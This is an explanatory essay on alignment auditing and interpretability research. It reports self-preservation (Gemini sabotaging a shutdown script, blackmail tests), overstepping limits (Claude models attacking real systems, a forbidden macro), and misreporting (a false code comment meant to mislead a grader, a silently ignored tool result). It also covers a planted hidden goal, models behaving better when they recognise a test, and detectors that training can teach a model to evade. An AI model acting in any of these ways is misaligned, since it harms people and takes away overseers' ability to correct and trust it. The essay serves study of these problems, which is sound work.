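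*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose goal was to please the reward model, the system that scores a language model's replies during training. The model acquired this goal in two stages. It first trained on text that included invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who noticed that the model favored chocolate in recipes still had to find the goal behind that behavior.

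According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, the most effective methods were sparse autoencoders, analysis of the training data, and prefills. In a prefill, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue, which can draw out things it would not say if asked. Of the three, only sparse autoencoders look inside the network.

People can play this game only once, because afterward they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers had software agents play it many times. Each agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the goal 13 percent of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. Interpretability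 tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the earlier agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. This makes the success less impressive, because the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text. Such a search would not help much if a model had developed a goal that no document describes.

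### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the measured rate rose to roughly 8 percent.

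When Anthropic later audited Claude Opus 4.6, it made such a vector by comparing the model's activations on two matched prompts, only one of which stated that the model was being tested. The model generally stayed coherent when steering changed its activations by about a tenth of their typical size.

Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes features that became active when Sonnet 4.5 read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Suppressing these features made the model mention tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. Even then, it was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. The audit therefore showed that the model's score was inflated, but not that the model was secretly malicious.

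The 8 percent figure does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. Steering only partly removed the awareness, so the rate without it could be higher. The rate could also be lower if the steering disturbed something else that keeps the model well behaved. The auditors were lucky that the score dropped suddenly to 0, which looked suspicious. A gradual decline might have been mistaken for progress. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a critical review of the DeepMind post, objects that the post offers no way to notice when a test has stopped tracking safety.

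This is still the clearest case of an internal method finding something that testing alone had missed, and it used a single direction rather than a circuit. A circuit might have shown which details of a prompt the model used to recognize a test, and whether it had a second way of recognizing tests that the steering did not affect.

### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Google DeepMind's interpretability team carried out the next investigation, which needed no access to activations. Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown script to finish a series of math problems. The team recreated the situation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Partway through the problems, the model received a message that asking for the next one would shut it down.

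The team read the model's written reasoning after it failed to comply. Gemini wrote that it needed to complete its task, or at least save its progress. If that reasoning was accurate, Gemini resisted because it had two conflicting instructions and no clear priority between them. The team tested this explanation by changing the instructions, and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look around the file system.

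| Instructions | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come, and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the machine will be wiped and given a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Written reasoning can be misleading, but here it was only the source of the hypothesis, which was then tested by changing the prompt.

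Gemini could still have a preference for survival despite this result. Palisade still saw some resistance with its own clarified prompts, which also worked less well in DeepMind's version of the test. The team concluded that behavior in this setting is too sensitive to wording to reveal a mild preference either way.

A critic of the investigation argued that a model without a survival drive may be as dangerous as one with it, if it works out in each task that a shutdown would get in its way. The reply was that an instruction that takes priority can stop such a model, while a model with its own goal may ignore the instruction. A circuit could help determine which kind of model Gemini is, though not which danger matters more. It would have to come with a good explanation of how the model weighs instructions against goals, which nobody has.

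### Turning activations into text

Steering requires a guess about what to look for. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, are meant for auditors who don't yet have a guess. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method compresses an activation and then reconstructs it, but the compressed form is ordinary text.

1. Record the activation h at one token, in one layer of the model under study.
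2. Insert h into the prompt of a second model, the verbalizer, in place of a word. The verbalizer writes a description of it.
3. Give only the description to a third model, the reconstructor, which outputs a vector ĥ.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖², and make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, and the reconstructor as a copy of its layers up to the one where h came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the pair by

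variance explained = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training signal doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the scores improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

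The descriptions also have some causal connection to behavior. For the couplet about the carrot, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words in the description of the newline. They reconstructed activations from both versions and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" in roughly half the attempts.

### What auditors learned about Claude Opus 4.6

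Early, unreleased versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne". It seemed to keep treating Russian as the user's real first language. This suggested that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. The auditors searched the training data and found such examples. A circuit would have added little, since the auditors had found the cause and could check it directly.

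A second problem looked more like deception. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive.

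They checked part of this account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and these outcompeted a feature for the tool's 92. This partial circuit confirmed where the answer came from, but it did not show that the model had no plan to deceive. That conclusion rests on the absence of any mention of such a plan in the earlier descriptions.

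The case closest to strategic deception comes from the audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model used a macro in a programming task whose instructions prohibited them, then added a line to its code declaring that it had not. The descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning. With a full circuit, auditors could have tested whether the expectation of fooling a grader caused the model to write the line or merely accompanied it.

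The auditors also looked for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not state. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. In ordinary programming sessions, they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text.

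Nobody can check these results against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make the model more or less suspicious. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measured rate, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to sound more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. This is good evidence that the method tracks relative changes in awareness, but a measured rate of 20 percent does not mean that the model suspects a test 20 percent of the time.

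### The planted goal without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had agents repeat the audit of the model with the planted goal, this time using an autoencoder trained only on ordinary text. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations during the reply. Some of these descriptions presented the behavior as an instance of known reward model biases. Agents could find the goal this way without access to the training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not why the model added it.

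The method was less useful to agents that could search the first-stage training text, which contained the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and mostly searched there. The descriptions helped them connect the model's odd habits to their causes, but did not help them find more habits.

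The success also depended on choosing the right layer. The autoencoder read activations from just before the middle of the network, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found features for reward-model bias. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The researchers therefore knew where to look from earlier work on this model's internals. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers without knowing which one was right.

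### Descriptions that are partly invented

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model is reading. For example, a description of a passage about Korean history mentioned a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Auditors can use these patterns, but researchers established them for claims about the text, which anyone can check. They may not hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

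*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which reports a test by outside researchers, explains why it is hard to show that a description is false. If a description says that a baking recipe is about dogs, it is probably not a true account of the computation, but nobody can rule out that it is. The post therefore avoids calling such descriptions false.

Because the verbalizer is itself a language model, it may infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. Researchers also cannot trace a statement back to a particular part of the activation. An auditor who reads "trying to mislead the grader" should treat it as a lead to investigate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

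Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so auditors cannot practically cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and agents routinely produce longer transcripts than that.

### Investigating real incidents

In 2026, investigators had to explain harm that models had already caused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside company had accidentally connected the test environment to the internet.

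Anthropic found the incidents by searching text. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found all four incidents, including the one the first search had missed, and nothing else as severe. Text searches can support the claim that nothing else was as severe because an attack on a real system leaves a record of commands and addresses, whereas a deceptive thought may leave no record in the text.

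Explaining why the models acted as they did is harder. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, writes that the models believed false information from the test environment. If so, they thought they were attacking imaginary targets. A model that suspected the targets were real and attacked anyway would be much more worrying, even if it typed the same commands. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the behavior partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

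In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so mistaken beliefs about access cannot explain the model's behavior. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. As in the shutdown case, the institute tested an explanation by changing the prompt, which required no access to the network's internals.

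Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, so interpretability is a natural tool for them. Lindsey also expects written reasoning to become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

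Anthropic therefore also monitors its deployed models using systems built on tools that translate internal activity into text. In the same December 2026 update, the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. That limit is sensible because the descriptions are often wrong in their details. A monitor can still be useful as a second check, because it might catch a problem that never appears in the text the model writes.

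### Where a circuit would have helped

| Case | What auditors used | What they found | What a full circuit could have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted goal | Features, training data, prefills, later text descriptions | A drive to please the reward model | How the goal produces each habit |
| Sonnet 4.5's test scores | Steering | Good behavior that partly depended on recognizing tests | Which cues reveal a test |
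| Gemini's resistance to shutdown | Written reasoning, changed prompts | Conflicting instructions | Whether a weak preference for survival remains |
| Opus 4.6 replying in Russian | Text descriptions, training data | Faulty training examples | Little |
| Opus 4.6 ignoring a tool | Text descriptions, an attribution graph | Reliance on an earlier answer | Whether the model planned to hide the conflict |
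| Mythos Preview's false statement | Text descriptions | Apparent intent to mislead a grader | Whether that intent caused the statement |
| 2026 hacking incidents | Transcript searches, changed prompts, study of internals | Harmful pursuit of a narrow task | Whether the models believed the targets were real |

In most of these cases, auditors wanted to know why a model had done something they had already noticed. They could propose a cause and test it, often easily. Circuits would have been most useful for questions about intent, but that is where researchers have the least idea what a circuit would look like. The hacking incidents would also be hard to explain with circuits because the models acted over many steps, and circuit methods usually explain one token.

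### Showing that nothing is there

None of these methods can show that a dangerous computation is absent. The clearest evidence comes from the blackmail test of Opus 4.6, in which the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In some transcripts, the model wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions of activations beside that statement did not mention suspicion. If the method can miss a thought that the model has just put into words, its failure to report other thoughts is weak evidence that they are absent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to describe some of what it represents, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

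Steering can similarly miss a tendency that the model has. If subtracting a direction doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may lack the tendency or may represent it in another direction.

Auditors can measure how often their methods catch problems that researchers have planted. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's real audit process this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent caught all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not learned to hide, and the sample was small. A process that catches only 37 percent of such models would still catch all three about 5 percent of the time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a larger test, with 56 models that have hidden behaviors and do not confess to them when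 asked.

Detection rates also determine how much a clean result is worth. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and auditors use a method that finds such goals 42 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal becomes

(0.10 × 0.58) / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) = 0.06

The audit has lowered the risk from 10 percent to 6 percent. A 95 percent detection rate would have lowered it to about 0.6 percent. Both calculations assume that real hidden goals are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody has established.

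A complete explanation would not depend on that assumption, but nobody has one for any deployed model, so auditors have to rely on detection rates.

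## What the work costs and where researchers think effort should go

Researchers rarely record how long a complete explanation takes to produce, so any estimate of the total effort has to start from a few rough figures.

### How long the case studies took

The most encouraging figure comes from the weight-sparse models, where each of three circuits took roughly one researcher-day to explain. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led that study, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that a day is often enough to understand such a circuit fully. That day does not include the time spent training the model or developing the method.

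An attribution graph takes a few hours of human effort to understand, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic's March 2025 announcement of the method. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every graph takes three hours, whether or not it yields insight, researchers spend about 12 hours for each useful one. A useful graph only partially explains one token on one prompt, and the estimate excludes the work of building the tools.

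The time estimate for the multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla is secondhand. Hendrycks and Hiscott, who are critics of the field, call that study an intensive, months-long effort in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), but they don't say how many people took part. Cammarata spent "many months" on neurons and circuits in image and language models, but that was a whole research program rather than the explanation of one behavior.

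The most complete explanations, those of modular addition, name choosing and Sokoban, all took a lot of work by hand, but none of the studies reports how much.

The field that would do this work is small. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that it had grown to a couple of hundred people. The *Reverse engineering* page of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse engineering. The same survey puts "pragmatic interpretability", which applies simple tools to specific safety problems, at 30 to 60. These estimates are rough and the groups overlap; the survey lists at least one researcher under both.

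### A simple cost model

Suppose auditors want to explain N behaviors. The researcher time this takes is roughly

T = N[(1 − r)h/s + v]

Here h is the number of hours a person needs to explain one behavior from scratch, r is the share of that work that earlier explanations save, and s is the factor by which software speeds up the rest. The last term, v, is the time people spend checking each finished explanation.

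Nobody has measured these quantities for the behaviors auditors care about, so the values below are invented. Take 1,000 behaviors that would each need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Suppose reuse saves half of that, software does the rest ten times faster, and checking takes 20 hours. Then

T = 1,000 × [(0.5 × 500)/10 + 20] = 1,000 × (25 + 20) = 45,000 hours

At 1,800 hours a year, that is 25 years of work for one person. The 100 to 200 researchers the survey estimates could finish it in six weeks to three months if they did nothing else.

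| Assumptions | Hours per behavior | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse or automation | 520 | 520,000 |
| Reuse saves half the work | 270 | 270,000 |
| The same, with software 10 times faster | 45 | 45,000 |
| The same, with software 100 times faster | 22.5 | 22,500 |
| The same, with software that works instantly | 20 | 20,000 |
| Software 100 times faster, and checking takes 2 hours | 4.5 | 4,500 |

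The total cannot fall below Nv, which is 20,000 hours here. The first tenfold speed-up saves 225,000 hours, and the second saves only 22,500. After that, auditors gain much more from faster checking than from faster agents.

Researchers can't save time by skipping the checks. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. Some regions passed by chance because the neuroscientists had tested many without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of problem in AI. Several standard methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Someone who tests 1,024 attention heads at the usual 5 percent threshold should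 expect about 51 to pass even if none matters.

One easy check is to run the same method on a random network and see whether the result looks just as convincing. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is. They note that different groups of neuroscientists reached different results from the same data and question. If that happens with circuits too, a proper check might need a second team and would take far more than 20 hours.

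The model also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only a quarter of explanations passed checking and researchers had to keep trying, the total would rise from 45,000 to 180,000 hours. The method might never work for some behaviors, however many attempts researchers made.

N is the hardest quantity to estimate because nobody knows whether a model's lies about cards, used cars and its own code would come from one mechanism or thousands. With the other values unchanged, explaining 10 mechanisms would take 450 hours, while 100,000 would take 4.5 million hours, or 2,500 years of one person's work. Wiblin raised with Nanda the related worry that a new model might deceive people in ways researchers had not seen in earlier models. Auditors could then explain every mechanism on their list without knowing whether the list was complete.

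### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a goal that would make advanced AI safer, then finding a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that researchers can use to track progress towards the goal. If the goal is to stop models from behaving differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress that behavior in one current model. The paper also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning. For open-ended exploration, the team aims to find out whether an idea is promising within about two weeks, or 80 hours of one person's time. That is less than a sixth of the 500 hours assumed above for a single circuit.

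The team made the change partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. The scores improved, but the researchers could not tell what an improvement meant for understanding a model. They learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built from interpretable features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

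The team also lists obstacles to complete explanations. Self-repair makes experimental results harder to interpret, and the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders shows no sign of disappearing. Models increasingly act over many steps and use tools, which makes the algorithm that researchers would have to explain much more complicated. The team calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't say that ambitious work should stop, but it thinks the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good elsewhere.

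Anthropic later changed its position. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding how AI systems work before they become overwhelmingly powerful. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the company's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term project of fully explaining networks. The team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of misbehavior. It still does basic research on how models think and how their training generalizes.

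The two teams work somewhat differently. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for validating a result at the end but not especially helpful along the way. Lindsey's team tends to start with an odd behavior and try many tools until it understands what is going on. This team, which the post says had five people, did the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests.

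These decisions are some evidence about the value of exhaustive reverse engineering, since both teams had spent years on ambitious work and had access to frontier models. But a company that has to release a model next month needs answers sooner than a university does, so the decisions are weaker evidence about whether the ambitious goal is achievable.

### Whether full understanding is possible

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that studying a neural network one part at a time is probably the wrong approach. They argue that the important patterns in a complex system arise from huge numbers of weak interactions, and they compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. They prefer representation engineering, which measures and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. The steering vector that Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5 is one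 example.

Chris Potts of Stanford replies to such arguments in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Potts observes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite the difficulty. Nanda makes a similar point in the interview with Wiblin. Researchers can rerun a network under identical conditions with one activation changed, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

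This is a good answer to the claim that networks are too complex to study, but a weaker one to the claim that they are too complex to explain in full, because a network that can be measured completely may still have no short description. Still, biologists have learned a great deal about animals without a complete account of any of them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a leading model probably cannot be compressed into a one-paragraph explanation. The model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they say, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. Any short explanation must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

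An explanation of one behavior doesn't have to describe the whole model, though. The circuit that closes quotation marks has nine connections, however complicated the rest of the network is. The argument is stronger against attempts to show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism anywhere.

Explanations have a mixed record on unusual cases. The three-step rule for choosing names failed when both names appeared twice, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. But researchers have used explanations to discover unusual cases, including the code marker that stops Claude 3.5 Haiku from breaking a line. DeepMind's team takes a middle view. It thinks networks have some readable structure that drives most of their behavior, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and it is willing to leave the tail unexplained.

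Their third argument is that the field has a poor track record. In one example, researchers used "saliency maps" to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. The maps hardly changed when other researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers, so they could not have shown what the network had learned. In another example, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared on a different set of texts.

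These criticisms are fair, but four of their five examples concern tools for finding or highlighting features. Only the Chinchilla study tried to explain a circuit, so the list is limited evidence against explaining circuits. The list also dates from May 2025, before the recent research on single neurons. Cammarata, who now thinks the outlook is far better than it seemed, describes a retrained image network as the first nontrivial network that feels mostly understandable. If this is right and holds for language models, it would lower h. But testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether such techniques work on models whose architectures are secret.

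In August 2025, Potts accepted one criticism of interpretability, being unable to point to a case where it had clearly made AI safer. For example, when a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behavior and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as is publicly known, they did not use circuit analysis. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 soon afterward is arguably a case where interpretability did make AI safer, although it relied on steering.

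Potts also describes how to assess a model if one's livelihood depended on the result. Most of the money would go to large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. Interpretability would get serious long-term investment, to prepare for when such tests stop working.

### The case for the ambitious goal

Gao makes the fullest argument for continuing the work. Gao thinks a mechanistic explanation would help when two hypotheses predict the same behavior, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. Gao compares this to debugging a program. Printing out a few values at a time gives a programmer small and sometimes misleading clues about a bug, while a debugger shows what the program is doing at each step and often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

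Gao also argues that understanding lasts longer than a fix that happens to work. A developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model than someone who, like a person repairing software by changing settings at random, can't predict when the fix will break. This is plausible, but so far the evidence shows algorithms carrying over between similar models, and nobody knows how much would carry over to a very different one.

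DeepMind's team worries that ambitious researchers can't tell whether they are making progress. Gao replies that they can measure it, for example by replacing a model's activations with the values their explanations predict and seeing how much its performance suffers. They can also use causal scrubbing, which tests whether a circuit does what they think it does. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao knows of, so researchers use weaker tests and try to move on to stronger ones. Gao takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve, though a skeptic could just as easily conclude that the goal is out of reach.

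One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked what "fully understanding" a network would mean, since nobody could hold all the details of a large model in mind. It might mean being able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But being certain of an answer would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change the answer, which again requires knowing everything. If the aim is only to get more reliable answers than simple methods provide, the commenter didn't see why anyone should call it ambitious.

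Gao doesn't answer this directly in the post, but admits that full understanding may be impossible. Gao hopes to proceed in steps, first producing an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and then using recurring patterns in it to make the next model easier to explain. In the cost model, r would then rise as researchers explained more behaviors. The first behaviors would take a lot of work to explain, and later ones much less.

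### How much time remains

Gao thinks full understanding is possible, but Nanda doubts it will come in time. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda says the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead, because researchers are unlikely to overcome the barriers before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level AI. Nanda used to think interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thinks it has a high chance of being a medium-sized one.

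DeepMind's team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to work that would help within two to five. It isn't sure that advanced AI will arrive that soon, but reasons that if it does, only research that has already produced something useful will matter. The team adds that frequent tests against reality would speed up research even if advanced AI were 20 years away, so its case for proxy tasks doesn't depend entirely on short timelines.

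In the cost model, the time required depends heavily on automation. The main example needs 45,000 hours to produce 1,000 explanations, which is well within the roughly 73,000 hours that 27 people would have working full time for 18 months. Without reuse or automation, the same explanations would take that team almost 11 years.

Another commenter on Gao's post is more hopeful, arguing that powerful AI may be more than a few years away and that AI could do much of the research. An approach might then deserve support if it could succeed with ten years of effort and a lot of AI labor, even if its results today look very limited.

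Better AI would speed up the work but also leave less time to do it. Agents that could explain circuits a hundred times faster would probably arrive at about the same time as the models that auditors most need to understand. Checking the agents' explanations would then take up most of the remaining time, and auditors might not want to delegate it to the same kind of system they are auditing.

### Whether short-term results lead anywhere

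Some objections to the pragmatic turn have little to do with feasibility or deadlines. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years.

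The post concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and says that part of the field should do it. But it says the field probably does too much of it already, because researchers enjoy it. It also says that a time limit probably does little harm, since anyone who still has good ideas after two weeks can decide to continue.

Ngo also distinguished scientific work on alignment from engineering. A scientific approach might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it worked, people would know in advance. An engineering approach might also reduce the danger, but only if people got lucky. Ngo feared that pragmatic interpretability would be engineering at best, and might drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

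Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements. Shah thinks that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure beforehand that they will. Any of this work could backfire, but Shah expects it to reduce the risk substantially overall. Ngo is less confident that the benefits outweigh the harms. Neither can point to much evidence, since the catastrophes they discuss haven't happened.

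*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, objects that researchers are trying to satisfy two standards at once, learning something about how a model works and improving a measurable result. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, but the pragmatic approach compares the results with those of simpler methods that don't require it. The essay predicts that the demand for measurable improvement will displace the goal of understanding models, leaving work that is slower than ordinary engineering and teaches less than real science.

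The essay's main example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which it says fail by both standards because they invent details and make untraceable statements. Those are real weaknesses for anyone trying to learn how a model works. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that auditing agents did measurably better with the method than without it.

DeepMind's team would also reject the choice between the two standards, because a proxy task can test understanding. For example, researchers might predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving someone, then try it. If a simpler method works better, the team advises using it, which avoids the extra work of looking inside the model.

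A more practical danger is that researchers get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal behind it. *Balancing rigor and utility*, which broadly supports the pragmatic turn, raises this as its main concern. DeepMind's post had already given the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. The post recommends that researchers regularly try to break their own proxy tasks. That will help with flaws they can think of, but a capable model may find others.

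Training makes this worse because a model trained on a detector's output may learn to avoid detection and keep the behavior. The hopeful commenter on Gao's post considers this the main limit on pragmatic methods. Companies can slow this learning, for instance by using the detector only to choose between training methods, but that still favors models that evade it. The commenter thinks a deeper explanation might be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause of a problem. Nobody has been able to test this, because a test would require a complete explanation of a behavior that a model has some reason to hide.
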